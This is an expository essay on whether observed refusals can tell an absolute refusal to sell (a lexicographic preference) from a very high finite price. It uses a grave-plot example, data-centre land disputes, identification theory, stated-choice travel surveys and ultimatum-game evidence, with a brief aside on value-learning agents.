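# Telling an absolute refusal to trade from a very high price using observed choices

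## Two explanations of a refusal

Economists usually infer what people value from what they choose, which they call revealed preference. If a woman refuses $150 for her bicycle and then sells it for $200, the lowest price she would have accepted is more than $150 and at most $200. But someone who turns down every offer for a family heirloom may have a price that no buyer has reached, or she may have no price at all, and her choices so far would look the same in both cases. Anyone predicting her answer to a much larger offer needs to know which is true, and that now includes engineers who build AI systems that infer people's wishes from their behaviour.

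Ana owns her family's grave plot. Ten buyers have each offered her $100,000 for it, and she has refused them all. A refusal here is the observed choice to turn an offer down, whatever the reason. An eleventh buyer is thinking of offering $10 million and wants to predict whether she will accept.

Ana's refusal may be absolute, meaning that she would accept no sum, or she may have a finite price, however high, which is the smallest sum she would accept. She turned down $100,000, so her price, if she has one, is higher than that. Both hypotheses therefore fit every choice anyone has seen her make. The eleventh buyer's offer of $10 million can distinguish them only if her price is no higher than that. If her price is $250,000, she will sell to the eleventh buyer, but if it is $50 million, she will refuse, just as she would if she had no price.

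Ana's ten refusals make it unlikely that she misheard or that the buyer caught her on a bad day. But the offer range, meaning the span from the lowest to the highest offer in the data, covers only one amount.

*Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million* (Gioino, 2026) reports on Ida Huddleston and her daughter Delsia Bare, whose family owns about 1,200 acres outside Maysville. An unnamed company wanted roughly half of the land for a data centre. It offered $60,000 an acre for Huddleston's 71 acres and $48,000 an acre for Bare's 463, over $26 million in all. Farmland in the county sells for about $6,000 an acre. They turned the offer down. "Money couldn't move what all I've got put in place here," Huddleston said. That sounds like absolute refusal, but someone who would sell for $100 million might sincerely say the same thing if they had never had to consider such an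 offer. According to a local television report, LEX 18's *Mason County mother, daughter reject millions as data center land dispute continues*, Huddleston has refused the same $60,000 an acre several times, which adds refusals to the record without widening the range of offers.

It also matters what exactly the person is refusing. BGR's *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers* describes Mervin Raudabaugh, who rejected around $15.7 million for his 261 acres and then took $1.9 million from a preservation programme in return for an easement that rules out any future use except agriculture. He still owns the land and can sell it. An observer who knew only about the developers might have concluded that Raudabaugh would not take money for the farm. But he sold the right to develop it for about $7,200 an acre, so he may have been refusing to give up its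 future as farmland. Ana, likewise, might give one answer to a developer and another to a cousin who would tend the graves. To keep her case simple, we assume that all eleven buyers want the plot for the same purpose.

### The dictionary rule

The technical term for absolute refusal is lexical priority, or a lexicographic preference, after the order of words in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "bat" because a comes before b, whatever letters follow. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) sets out the corresponding rule for bundles of goods, in which the first good that differs between two bundles determines which one is preferred. With the goods numbered in order of priority, a person strictly prefers bundle x to bundle y when xᵢ > yᵢ for the smallest i at which they differ.

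The pair (plots, dollars) describes Ana's situation. Under lexical priority, she compares bundles by plots first and uses dollars only to break ties. She therefore prefers (1, 0) to (0, 10,000,000), because the first bundle has more plots. She still values money, so she prefers (1, 500) to (1, 400), where the plots are equal.

Mandler recalls a famous result that Gérard Debreu proved in 1954. Economists like to summarise a preference with a utility function, which gives each bundle one number so that preferred bundles get higher numbers. Debreu showed that no utility function can represent a lexicographic preference over goods that come in continuous amounts. Roughly, every amount of the top-priority good would need its own separate stretch of the number line, and there are more amounts than the line has room for stretches. Ana's plot, though, is either hers or not, and with only two levels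 the difficulty goes away. Score each bundle as

plots + d / (d + 1),

where d is the number of dollars. The money term creeps up towards 1 and never arrives, so no sum makes up for the lost plot. An absolute refusal can therefore sit inside an ordinary table of finite scores, provided that the score for money levels off.

Only the part of the full dictionary rule about selling matters for Ana's case, because her refusals are not evidence about the rest. Under the full rule, she would also spend every dollar she has to keep the plot, and hardly anyone lives like that. Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that people cannot spend all their resources on any one thing. Ana might turn down every buyer and still let the plot go rather than lose her house over the cemetery's fees.

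### What more of the same data could settle

Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *identification*, call two hypotheses observationally equivalent when they imply the same probabilities for practically everything that an observer could see. Whether two hypotheses are equivalent depends on the kind of data. If the only data are Ana's answers to offers of $100,000, absolute refusal and a price of $250,000 are equivalent, since she refuses every time under both. An offer of $300,000 would distinguish these two hypotheses, because she would accept it if her price were $250,000, but it would not distinguish absolute refusal from a price of $50 million.

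A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would leave only one possible value for it. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) places this question before any question of estimation. Ana's price is not identifiable from her refusals of $100,000. Even after a thousand more, her price could be any figure above $100,000, or she could have no price at all.

Some things about Ana are still identifiable. Dufour and Hsiao extend the definition to anything that can be calculated from the unknowns, which is identifiable if all observationally equivalent hypotheses yield the same value for it. Ana's answer to another $100,000 offer is identifiable because she says no under every surviving hypothesis. So is her answer to $50,000, assuming that a person who refuses a sum would refuse less. Her answer to $10 million is not identifiable, because she accepts under some surviving hypotheses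 and refuses under others.

Lewbel illustrates the same limit with an experimenter who sets the temperature and records what happens. The experimenter learns how the outcome depends on temperature, but only at temperatures the equipment can reach, which may not include a million degrees. Lewbel also stresses that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment. The modest conclusion about $100,000 requires one too, since it assumes that Ana's attachment to the plot will be the same next week as it was last week. That assumption is reasonable, but ten refusals do not prove it.

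### A learner that has to answer for Ana

Suppose Ana hands her correspondence to a software agent, which must learn from her ten replies how to answer the eleventh buyer. The agent is a value learner, a system that infers what people want from their choices and acts on the inference. Many value learners represent what they infer as a reward function, which gives outcomes or actions a numerical score.

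Suppose the agent's reward function gives one point for every $100,000 and a fixed number of points for keeping the plot. Ana's refusals require only that the plot be worth more than one point. If the agent settles on 2, it will sell for anything above $200,000, but if it settles on 500, it will refuse any offer up to $50 million. Both scores fit all ten refusals, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than the refusals.

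The prior is everything the learner assumes before it sees any data. The word often means a set of stated probabilities, but here it also includes the form of the model, any penalty on large parameters and the training procedure. The agent's prior already includes the assumption that each $100,000 is worth one point. This rules out absolute refusal, because a large enough sum will exceed any finite score for the plot.

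### What Ana would do, what she values, what the learner will do

Three questions are easy to confuse here: what Ana would do if someone actually offered her the $10 million, what she values when she thinks it over, and what a learner trained on her choices would do with the offer. The answers can differ. Ana might sell and believe for the rest of her life that she had done wrong, while the learner, acting on its own, would have refused.

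Psychologists call the values behind such refusals protected values, or often sacred values. Baron and Leshner describe them as values that people think they should not sacrifice for any compensating benefit, however small the sacrifice or large the benefit. The earlier *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) treats them as absolute rules about actions rather than about consequences. On that account, Ana may hold that one does not sell a grave, whatever the sale would bring. Baron and Leshner say explicitly that they are not concerned with behaviour. People who endorse protected values surely violate them, they write, and a person who finds that she has done so may regret the act and keep the value.

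Delsia Bare's case shows how little a choice can reveal about whether someone would refuse any price. Gioino reports that Bare signed a contract to sell, partly, she said, because she feared what might happen if the company invoked eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for public use. Soon afterwards, she and her mother pulled out. Her recorded choice would be an acceptance at $48,000 an acre or a refusal, depending on when the record ended. She later said, "I never wanted to leave my land." That may be true, but neither record could establish it. Choices reflect what people fear and have been told as well as what they value. To separate these, one needs to know how values lead to choices, which has to be assumed because the choices themselves don't show it.

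Asking people directly only partly solves the problem. In Baron and Leshner's opening experiment, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 situations and asked which were unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. For cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, 58% said never. The interviewer then asked the students to try to think of a benefit that would make each of these acts acceptable, and for the forest, 69% of those who had said never could think of one. Yet across all the situations, only about 10% of the "never" answers changed. I don't know whether a student's considered value is the original answer or the exception they thought of a few minutes later, and a table of purchases can't show which it is.

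The discussion below therefore covers only what Ana and the learner do. The learner's designers can test how it responds to a $10 million offer. It is much harder to establish whether Ana would respond the same way, because hardly anyone has seen a person in her position receive such an offer.

### Why extreme offers are missing from the data

Extreme offers are rare because buyers can buy elsewhere. When Huddleston and Bare refused, the company assembled its site from willing neighbours. Gioino reports that the local planning commission has approved the rezoning of more than 2,000 acres, and the data centre, if built, will stand next to the family's farm. The company never had to find out whether Huddleston would take $120,000 an acre, or $1 million. The offer she refused was already ten times the local price, and the question about Ana concerns a sum one hundred times the highest offer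 Ana has seen. Buyers stop bidding when they lose interest, which may happen far below the seller's price.

A researcher could offer more than buyers do, but would have to pay if a real offer were accepted. If Ana's price is below $10 million, finding that out with a $10 million offer costs $10 million and yields one observation. Baron and Leshner paid their interview subjects $3 each, and researchers with budgets like that ask about hypothetical benefits instead.

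Imaginary offers this large are hard to take seriously. In a follow-up questionnaire, Baron and Leshner let people answer that they could imagine exceptions to a value but that these exceptions do not occur in the real world. They note that such people can appear to hold an absolute value without really holding one, and should in principle give way when a real exception arises. Ana's "never" could likewise be a judgement about which offers actually arrive. People can also doubt real offers. Huddleston calls the company's offer a scam, and Bare complained to LEX 18 that the buyer would not reveal who it was. A seller who doubts that she will be paid can refuse without revealing anything about her price.

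For some goods the obstacle is law or ethics. In *Omission and Compromise*, Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure how firmly Italians of different political leanings hold their moral values. They began with an existing scale that asks how much money a person would need to, for example, kick a dog hard in the head or stick a pin into a child's palm. When they tried a translation on 23 psychology students, they found, among other problems, that some items described crimes or cruelty rather than moral concerns. They then wrote milder items about neglecting a duty, such as not caring for those who suffer, with answers running from "I would not agree to do it for money" to agreeing for less than 10 euros. An experimenter could not ethically pay anyone to carry out the original items. The milder items include being "pure in your soul", and it is not obvious how an experimenter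 would check that a participant had stopped being pure.

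## What a finite record of refusals can show

Buyers stop bidding long before the extreme sums, so a record like Ana's ends at some highest refused offer, M, which for her is $100,000. Absolute refusal and every price above M fit her record equally well. The proof relies on three assumptions: she accepts an offer exactly when it is at least her price, her price stays the same from one offer to the next, and she makes no mistakes. The last assumption is the least realistic, and we drop it at the end.

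Every offer in the record is M or less, so a woman whose price is above M would refuse them all. A woman with no price would also refuse them all. Both hypotheses therefore give the record a probability of 1. A woman whose price is M or less would have accepted M, which Ana refused, so this hypothesis gives the record a probability of 0. The remaining possibilities are that Ana has a price above M or has no price at all, so the record gives a lower bound on her price but no upper bound.

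The proof does not depend on the number of offers. Ana's first refusal eliminated every price up to $100,000. The next nine refusals were certain under every remaining hypothesis, so they eliminated nothing. Suppose instead that each buyer had doubled the previous bid, starting from $100,000. The tenth would have offered $51.2 million. If Ana had refused them all, the same number of letters would have made the lower bound 512 times higher. If she had refused the first bid but accepted a later one, her price would lie between the bid she accepted and the one before it.

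Ten refusals can still make absolute refusal more probable, but only by eliminating low prices. Suppose the eleventh buyer initially assigns 20% to absolute refusal, 50% to prices up to $100,000 and 30% to higher prices. The first refusal rules out prices up to $100,000, which raises the other two probabilities to 40% and 60%. Absolute refusal is now twice as probable as it was, but the odds between it and a higher price are still 2 to 3, and the other nine refusals do not change them.

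Records that include both acceptances and refusals can set an upper limit on a person's valuation as well as a lower one. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, reanalysed a survey in which residents of the Southern Appalachians chose among investments to repair streams, forests and bird populations. Under only mild assumptions about the shape of people's preferences, the average household's willingness to pay for one set of improvements was between $44 and $210. A conventional statistical model of the same survey gave a single figure, $49, because it assumed more. Ana's replies give only a lower limit.

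### Several goods at once

Suppose some offers to Ana include a substitute plot in a newer cemetery as well as money. Suppose also that she follows the dictionary rule, putting her family's plot first, the substitute second and cash last. A record with more kinds of trade might seem more likely to reveal the rule.

It need not, as Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, prove for goods that come in finitely many levels. They compare the dictionary rule with a weighted sum, which multiplies the level of each good by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Economists and marketers use weighted sums to describe people who do trade one good for another. Number the goods in order of priority, and write βₖ for the weight on good k. The weighted sum ranks every combination exactly as the dictionary rule does if, and only if,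 for every good k,

βₖ × (smallest difference between levels of k) > the total, over all lower goods j, of βⱼ × (largest difference between levels of j).

This is because, on the first good where two bundles differ, the bundle with more of that good gains at least the left-hand side. It can lose at most the right-hand side on all the goods below, so its total is always higher. If the inequality fails for some good, a bundle that is better on that good by the smallest possible step, but loses as much as possible on the goods below, no longer has the higher total.

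For Ana, we can count cash in steps of $100,000, from nothing up to $1 million, and give each step a weight of 1, so cash adds at most 10 points. The substitute plot needs a weight above 10, say 11. The family plot has to outweigh the best possible offer, the substitute plus $1 million, which scores 21, so we give it 22. These weights also preserve Ana's lower priorities, since the substitute without cash scores 11 and $1 million without the substitute scores 10.

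The eleventh buyer's offer of $10 million scores 100. An agent with these weights would accept it, as it would any cash sum above $2.2 million, while someone following the dictionary rule would refuse. With weights of 101 and 202, the agent would refuse $10 million too, but it would still sell for some larger sum unless the score for money levels off, as d / (d + 1) does.

We can also learn little about Ana's price from the weights, since a weight of 22,000 on the family plot would reproduce the same choices up to $1 million as a weight of 22. Kohli and Jedidi warn against reading such weights as measures of value. When they gave error-free lexicographic choices to LINMAP, a standard program for fitting weighted sums, it stopped after finding the most important attribute and set the weights on all the others to zero. Taken literally, such an output for Ana would imply that she doesn't care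 whether she has $1 or $1 million.

The same paper reports a study from 2001 in which 69 MBA students rated 16 hypothetical laptops that differed in price, brand, memory, processor speed and hard drive. Kohli and Jedidi fitted a weighted sum and several kinds of lexicographic rule to each student's ratings. A weighted sum can always reproduce a lexicographic rule, so the lexicographic rule could never fit better. They therefore assigned a student to a lexicographic rule whenever the weighted sum did not fit significantly better, which classified 46 of the 69 students as lexicographic. Preferring the more restrictive model is reasonable, but it is a convention, and the finding that two-thirds of the students were lexicographic depends on it.

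Among the 42 students whose rules went through the attributes one at a time, half put brand first. Prices ran only from $1,999 to $2,895, so this ordering shows that a price difference of $896 did not outweigh brand. Nobody would infer that these students would pay any sum for a Dell. Kohli and Jedidi say that the order of attributes depends on the range of levels, and that a consumer who saw absurdly high prices might reject the most expensive machines before considering anything else. The corresponding inference about Ana, whose good is a grave, seems more natural because of what people already know about graves, but her choices support it no better than the students' choices support the inference about them.

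### Goods in continuous amounts

The theorem about weighted sums requires finitely many levels. When both goods vary continuously, Debreu's result applies instead, and a short argument shows why it holds.

Suppose Ana owned farmland, could hold any real number of acres, and ranked bundles by acres first and dollars second. Suppose also that a utility function represented her ranking by giving higher numbers to bundles she prefers. For each acreage r, she prefers r acres and $1 to r acres and no money, so there is a gap between the numbers for those two bundles. If s is more than r, she prefers s acres and no money to r acres and $1, so the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. Every gap contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each acreage can be matched with a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, as Georg Cantor showed, so no such utility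 function can exist.

For Ana's ranking to have a utility function, there must be a list of bundles, possibly endless, such that whenever she prefers one bundle to another, some bundle on the list lies between them in her ranking or ties with one of them. Under the dictionary rule, the list would need a separate entry for every acreage, and even an endless list cannot include them all. Kohli and Jedidi offer a more intuitive explanation in a footnote. They say that someone with this ranking is never indifferent between two different bundles, so she has no indifference curves from which to build a utility function. That cannot be the whole reason, because Mandler constructs preferences that also rule out such indifference but do have utility functions.

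A finite set of choices cannot reveal this difference, because an observer can number the observed bundles from worst to best, and those numbers are a utility function for everything observed. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2010) uses this same order as an example. The order has no utility function, yet no finite set of choices made according to it could refute the theory that the chooser is maximising one. Debreu's contradiction does not arise in a finite record because it requires uncountably many acreages.

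Sydney Afriat published a theorem in 1967 that supports a similar point about shopping. The data are a finite list of prices and what a shopper bought at those prices. Suppose the purchases fit some preference under which some slightly different bundle is always better. Then they also fit a utility function that is continuous, rises with the quantities of the goods, and is concave, which roughly means that mixtures have higher utility than extremes.

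Imagine a shopper who puts flowers for the grave ahead of bread and spends her whole budget on flowers, whatever they cost. If a bunch of flowers never cost more than 50 times as much as a loaf while anyone was watching, the utility function

100 × bunches + loaves

leads to exactly the same purchases. Under it, a dollar spent on flowers adds more than a dollar spent on bread until flowers cost 100 times as much. Past that point a shopper with this utility function would switch to bread, and the real one would not. The highest price ratio on record plays the same part here that M plays for Ana.

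Continuity is the assumption that someone who prefers one bundle to another still does so after a small enough change in either. Afriat's theorem implies that if a finite list of purchases fits any preference of the kind the theorem describes, it also fits a continuous one. Such data can therefore never show that continuity, taken by itself, is false, so economists who assume it need some other reason. Banzhaf points out that part of the theorem's equivalence fails when people choose from a menu of separate options instead of buying any combination they can afford. Ana chooses from such a menu, since she can only keep or sell, so her case rests on the direct proof about M.

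Assuming that Ana's preferences are continuous would not settle whether her refusal is absolute. The score plots + d / (d + 1), where d is dollars, is continuous in dollars, but someone who ranks options by it would not sell a plot for any sum, because the second term stays below 1. For land that Ana could divide, continuity does exclude the strict dictionary rule. If she prefers an acre and $500 to an acre and $400, she must also prefer $500 and an acre minus a small enough sliver to an acre and $400, so she would sell the sliver for $100. She could still refuse every sum for the whole acre.

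### What a choice can refute

Chambers and colleagues begin with Karl Popper's example of the swans. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white and proves the claim that a non-white swan exists. No number of white swans can refute the second claim. Absolute refusal, the claim that Ana refuses every sum, is like the first claim because a single acceptance refutes it. The claim that Ana has some price is like the second. One acceptance proves it, but no number of refusals refutes it, because there is always a higher sum that nobody has tried.

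A single refusal of $1 million refutes the claim that Ana's price is below $1 million, provided that a larger sum never makes a person less willing to sell. Under that assumption, anyone who would sell for less would also sell for $1 million. Without it, refuting the claim would require offering her every sum below $1 million, which is about 100 million offers if one counts in cents. The assumption can fail. Ida Huddleston called the $60,000 an acre she was offered a scam, and an offer of $600,000 might have looked even more like one.

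Chambers and colleagues find the empirical content of a theory by weakening it just enough that finite data could refute every remaining claim. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2014) defines this content as the least restrictive theory that is observationally equivalent to the original. This procedure reduces the theory that Ana has a price to the claim that if she accepts one sum, she accepts any larger sum. Ana would satisfy that claim even if she never accepted any sum. The theory that she has a price therefore has the same empirical content as the theory that she either has a price or refuses every sum. The procedure leaves the theory of absolute refusal unchanged, because if it is false, there is some sum that Ana would accept.

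The hypothesis of absolute refusal runs a risk of being refuted that the hypothesis of a very high price does not, but this alone does not make it the better scientific hypothesis. An offer of $10 million can count in its favour only after somebody has made the offer and Ana has refused. So far, she has refused an offer of $100,000.

An assumption that is untestable alone can yield a testable claim when combined with another. Suppose the eleventh buyer believes that everyone has a price, and also that nobody who has a price for a grave plot would hold out for more than $1 million. If Ana refuses $1 million, he must either raise his limit or conclude that she has no price. Her refusal gives him no reason to choose one over the other. Chambers and colleagues show that combining assumptions can produce a new testable claim only when at least one of them makes claims that finite data cannot refute,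 which here is the belief that everyone has a price.

They also distinguish failing to observe something from observing that it is absent. A land registry lists completed sales but not rejected offers, so it can never raise the lower bound on Ana's price, though it could refute her absolute refusal by listing a sale. If the registry showed that no plot in the cemetery had ever been sold, an investigator could not tell whether the owners had refused offers or never received any.

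Chambers and colleagues recount the economist Paul Samuelson's argument that when a theory includes claims no data could refute, one should keep the testable part and drop the rest. For Ana, this means keeping the claims that she refuses $100,000 and that more money never makes her less willing. This is good advice for someone who only wants to avoid unsupported claims. But the eleventh buyer has to decide about $10 million, and the testable part includes no prediction for that sum, so he needs a further assumption or observation.

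### Allowing for mistakes

People misread letters and sign things under pressure. Delsia Bare signed a contract to sell and soon pulled out. Because an acceptance can be a mistake, a single one does not conclusively refute absolute refusal.

Suppose that Ana gives the opposite of her intended answer 5% of the time, independently on each occasion. If she has no price, she accepts any given offer 5% of the time. If her price is below the offer, she accepts 95% of the time. One acceptance favours a price below the offer over no price by 19 to 1, and a second acceptance of the same sum raises this to 361 to 1. With an error rate of 20%, the figures are only 4 to 1 and 16 to 1. The calculation depends on the mistakes being independent. If Ana mistook the contract for a lease, she might accept twice for the same reason.

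Repeated refusals also become useful. A single refusal of $100,000 no longer excludes a price of $80,000, because it might have been a slip. The probability of ten slips in a row is about one in ten trillion, so the nine extra refusals make the lower bound much more secure. They still don't help distinguish between hypotheses above that bound. A woman with a price of $50 million and a woman with no price each refuse $100,000 with a probability of 95%, so each would refuse ten times in a row, as Ana did, about 60% of the time. If mistakes are more common when an offer is close to the person's price, the ten refusals are also evidence against a price of $101,000, since someone that near to selling would probably have slipped at least once, but they are almost no evidence against a price of $50 million.

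Kohli and Jedidi tested how errors affect their procedure by simulating choices from known rules, reversing 5% or 20% of the comparisons at random, and checking whether the procedure identified the right kind of rule. When simulated consumers used a weighted sum over eight attributes, made 20% errors and compared only 24 products, the procedure correctly classified them as traders in 35% of the runs and as lexicographic in the rest. It was right in 90% of the runs with 48 products and in all of them with 64. More data helped because these consumers' weights led them to make visible trade-offs among the products on offer. If their weights had satisfied the inequality that makes a weighted sum copy a lexicographic rule, adding products with the same range of levels would not have helped.

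An observer also has to limit the size of the mistakes. Banzhaf notes that if errors can be any size, every utility function fits every set of choices. For example, Ana might have a price of $50 and have made ten enormous mistakes. He therefore chooses the preferences that require the smallest errors. In the Appalachian survey, 97% of the observations then required no error, and the average error was worth about $0.75, compared with about $75 in the conventional model of the same choices.

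Measuring Ana's mistakes in dollars would favour the hypothesis that she has a price. Suppose she refuses $100,000 ten times, then accepts it the eleventh time. If her price is $100,001, she has made a one-dollar mistake. If her refusal is absolute, the mistake can't be measured in dollars, because no larger offer would have made accepting right. Someone who minimises errors in dollars will therefore conclude that her price is just above $100,000, while someone who only counts mistakes will find one under either hypothesis and remain undecided.

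## Testing with larger offers

Nobody has offered Ana more than $100,000, so the obvious way to learn more is to raise the offer. Researchers who run choice surveys have considered this too, because they often find people who never trade. In these surveys, people choose between hypothetical options, such as a slow, cheap journey and a fast, expensive one, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much people would pay to save an hour. A traveller who always chooses the fast journey reveals only a lower limit on that amount, just as Ana's refusals set only a lower limit on what the plot is worth to her.

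### Travellers who always choose the same way

In *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007) studied lexicographic answers in three Norwegian surveys from 2002 and 2003. They classed answers as lexicographic when a respondent took the trip that was best on the same attribute in every choice in a set of six or nine, whatever the reason. Each choice was between two trips, for example a 33-minute drive costing €1.80 and a 27-minute drive costing €2.26. One survey covered 278 car commuters, whose trips differed in cost, travel time and a third attribute, such as traffic information. The others covered public transport in Oslo, with 879 respondents, and bus travel and parking in Tønsberg, with 1,105.

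In the commuter survey, 21% to 24% of respondents answered this way, depending on the set of choices, and most of them always took the faster trip. The figures were 26% to 33% in Oslo and 22% to 30% among bus passengers in Tønsberg. Among Tønsberg's drivers, 41% answered this way, and nearly all of that 41% always chose the cheapest parking.

The trips these respondents compared never differed much. Each respondent described a usual journey, and for most attributes the software set the best and worst levels 25% either side of it. Someone whose usual trip took 30 minutes and cost €2 would see times from 22.5 to 37.5 minutes and prices from €1.50 to €2.50. If only time and price differed, the best offer for taking a slower trip would save €1 for an extra 7.5 minutes, or €8 an hour. Anyone who valued their time at more than that would always choose the faster trip.

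Killi and colleagues think most lexicographic answers came from people whose preferences were strong but finite, and that the ranges offered were too narrow to show this. Part of their evidence comes from asking respondents, before they chose, how much the difference between the best and worst level of each attribute mattered. In the commuter survey, 77% of lexicographic answers came from people who called the difference in the relevant attribute "very important", compared with 42% among those who traded. For bus passengers in Tønsberg, the figures were 72% and 39%.

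The income results also suggest that people were weighing time against money. People with higher household incomes were more likely to always choose the faster trip, and public transport users with lower incomes were more likely to always choose the cheaper one. Weighing time against money would produce this pattern because a euro matters less to someone with more money. The dictionary rule doesn't predict it, although richer people might happen to be more likely to put time first.

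Most of these respondents also believed they had weighed several attributes. When the researchers asked how many attributes had been decisive, only 36% of the lexicographic group in the commuter survey said one. The figure was 32% in Tønsberg and 10% in Oslo.

### How well the evidence supports narrow ranges

The answers about importance are weaker evidence than they seem, because a commuter who put time above everything else would also call it very important. The software also used these answers to decide which trips to show, so a respondent's choices were not an independent check on the answers.

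The last set of choices in the commuter survey gives a better clue. For this set, the researchers cut the range from 25% to 10% either side of the usual trip. Among people who always chose the faster trip, the share who called the difference in time very important fell from about 86% to 66%. Under a strict dictionary rule, even a tiny difference in time decides the choice, but these people seem to have cared how large the difference was.

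A proper test of the narrow-range explanation would hold the loss of time fixed and raise the compensation, but the same cut shrank times and prices together. For the 30-minute, €2 trip, the most tempting offer became a saving of 40 cents for three extra minutes, which is still €8 an hour. If narrow ranges produce lexicographic answers, an even narrower range should produce more of them, yet the share who always chose the faster trip fell slightly, from 19% to 17%. The last set also included traffic information, which did not shrink, so time mattered less in comparison. The small fall is therefore compatible with ordinary trading.

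The small number of people who kept up the pattern doesn't settle much either. In the first set, 21.7% of the commuters always chose the faster trip, but only 8.3% did so in all three sets. Many of those who stopped may have been traders who eventually saw a good enough bargain, but a similar drop would occur among people who all followed a dictionary rule and slipped 5% of the time. About 63% of them would get through the first nine choices without a slip, and 25% would get through all 27. The number with a perfect record would therefore fall by 60%, close to the observed fall of 62%.

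Killi and colleagues acknowledge that they could have tested their explanation more directly by giving different groups different ranges. Their conclusion is plausible for commuting, where hardly anyone has a principle at stake, but less safe to apply to Ana, because people do have principles about graves.

### Strong preference, shortcuts and protest

*Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data* (Hess, Rose and Polak, 2010) gives three explanations for people who always choose the same option in a survey. They may like it so much that the survey never offers a good enough alternative. They may be bored, confused or using a shortcut to get through the questions. Or they may be protesting. For example, a driver who opposes road tolls may reject every toll road in the survey, however much time it would save, perhaps in the hope of influencing policy.

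All three explanations fit the results of a 1994 survey in South Yorkshire, held before a new tram line opened. Researchers asked 99 car users to choose 12 times between driving and the tram, and 46 of them chose the car every time. Some presumably preferred driving by a wide margin. But many respondents to the survey said that noise from the tram's construction had disturbed them, so some may have chosen the car to protest against the project. Hess and colleagues conclude that it is generally impossible to tell which explanation is right without more information from respondents.

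Larger offers help with only part of this problem. If a car user switches to the tram when it becomes cheap enough, the earlier choices were probably not a protest or a mechanical habit. If the same person keeps choosing the car, all three explanations remain possible, because someone who has stopped reading the questions will not notice the lower fare. Similarly, Ana could refuse $1 million because she throws away all letters from property buyers.

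Chance can produce the same pattern. In *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, Rouwendal and Blaeij question the practice of removing people with lexicographic answers from the data. They argue that answers that look lexicographic are compatible with the logit model, a standard model in which people weigh attributes but choose with some randomness. For example, a traveller who has an 85% chance of taking the cheaper trip each time has a 27% chance of taking it in all of eight choices and a 7% chance of taking it in all of 16.

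Real answers are at least that noisy. Hess and colleagues reanalysed a 2004 Danish survey in which 2,197 people made up to eight choices between a cheaper trip and a faster one. More than half contradicted themselves by agreeing to pay one price for an hour saved in one question and refusing a lower price in another.

In the same survey, 16% of respondents always chose the cheaper trip and 6% always chose the faster one. Hess and colleagues estimated the value of an hour with and without these groups.

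| Respondents included | Number of people | Estimated value of an hour (Danish kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,197 | 37.92 |
| Without those who always chose the cheaper trip | 1,848 | 56.12 |
| Without those who always chose the faster trip | 2,072 | 28.32 |
| Without either group | 1,723 | 44.20 |

Excluding the people who always saved money raises the estimate by 48%, and excluding those who always saved time lowers it by 25%. Removing these people is an improvement if they answered carelessly, but if they meant their answers, it removes the people with the most extreme values because those values are extreme. A researcher studying what owners of grave plots would accept would lose Ana and everyone like her by dropping everyone who refused every offer. Keeping her in an ordinary model is also a problem, because the model will produce a finite price for her that comes mostly from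 its own assumptions.

Hess and colleagues also tried to separate protest from preference statistically. In an Australian survey on road pricing, 41% of commuters always chose the route with the lowest toll. To account for objections to tolls themselves, the researchers added a fixed deduction for any route with a toll, however small. The estimated value of an hour of free-flowing driving, measured against tolls, then rose from A$9.57 to A$16.90, as expected if protest had been holding it down. But in a similar Australian survey, the same adjustment lowered the estimate from A$17.39 to A$15.31. The method is also of limited use for Ana, because any fixed deduction for selling a grave would be finite, so a model that included one would already assume that she has a price.

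### What happens when offers rise

If people refuse to trade because the offers are too small, researchers can go back to them with larger ones. *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour* (Cairns and van der Pol, 2004) starts from the possibility that researchers have not shown these people the right trade-offs. Killi and colleagues cite this study and three others for the view that raising the compensation may increase the share of people who trade.

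Another design gives different people different ranges of offers. Rosenberger, Peterson and colleagues (2001), in *Dispositions for Lexicographic Preferences of Environmental Goods*, asked people to choose between public goods, private goods and sums of money. The sums ran from $10 to $700 in one version and from $10 to $9,000 in the other. Some respondents in each version chose in a way that could be lexicographic. A respondent who prefers an environmental good to every sum in the $700 version might have taken $800, but the same answer in the $9,000 version rules that out. If researchers assign the versions at random, the difference between the shares of respondents who refuse every sum estimates the share of people whose price is between $700 and $9,000. It doesn't show how many of those who refuse $9,000 would accept a larger sum.

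Rosenberger and colleagues also measured people's attitudes to nature. These attitudes made the most difference among people who placed a low value on environmental goods and people whose choices looked lexicographic. The researchers think their results support the idea that people with a duty-based ethic towards nature tend to refuse trade-offs. This makes boredom a less likely explanation, since there is no obvious reason why bored people would hold particular views about nature. But someone who feels a duty to protect a forest might still accept a very high price for it, so we cannot use these attitudes to tell a very high price from an absolute refusal to trade.

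Experiments with real money show how much a refusal can depend on the stakes. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. People often reject low offers, apparently because they would rather have nothing than accept an unfair share. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in villages in northeast India with pots of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees. They worded the instructions to encourage low offers, since responders rarely reject generous ones. With the 20-rupee pot, people rejected offers about as often as in earlier experiments. With the 20,000-rupee pot, only one of 24 responders rejected the offer.

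Nearly all of these villagers probably had a price, though an observer who had seen only the 20-rupee games might have thought that some of them would never accept an unfair split. This result is better evidence that refusals at low stakes can mislead than it is that Ana would sell, because rejecting an insulting offer from a stranger is different from keeping a family grave.

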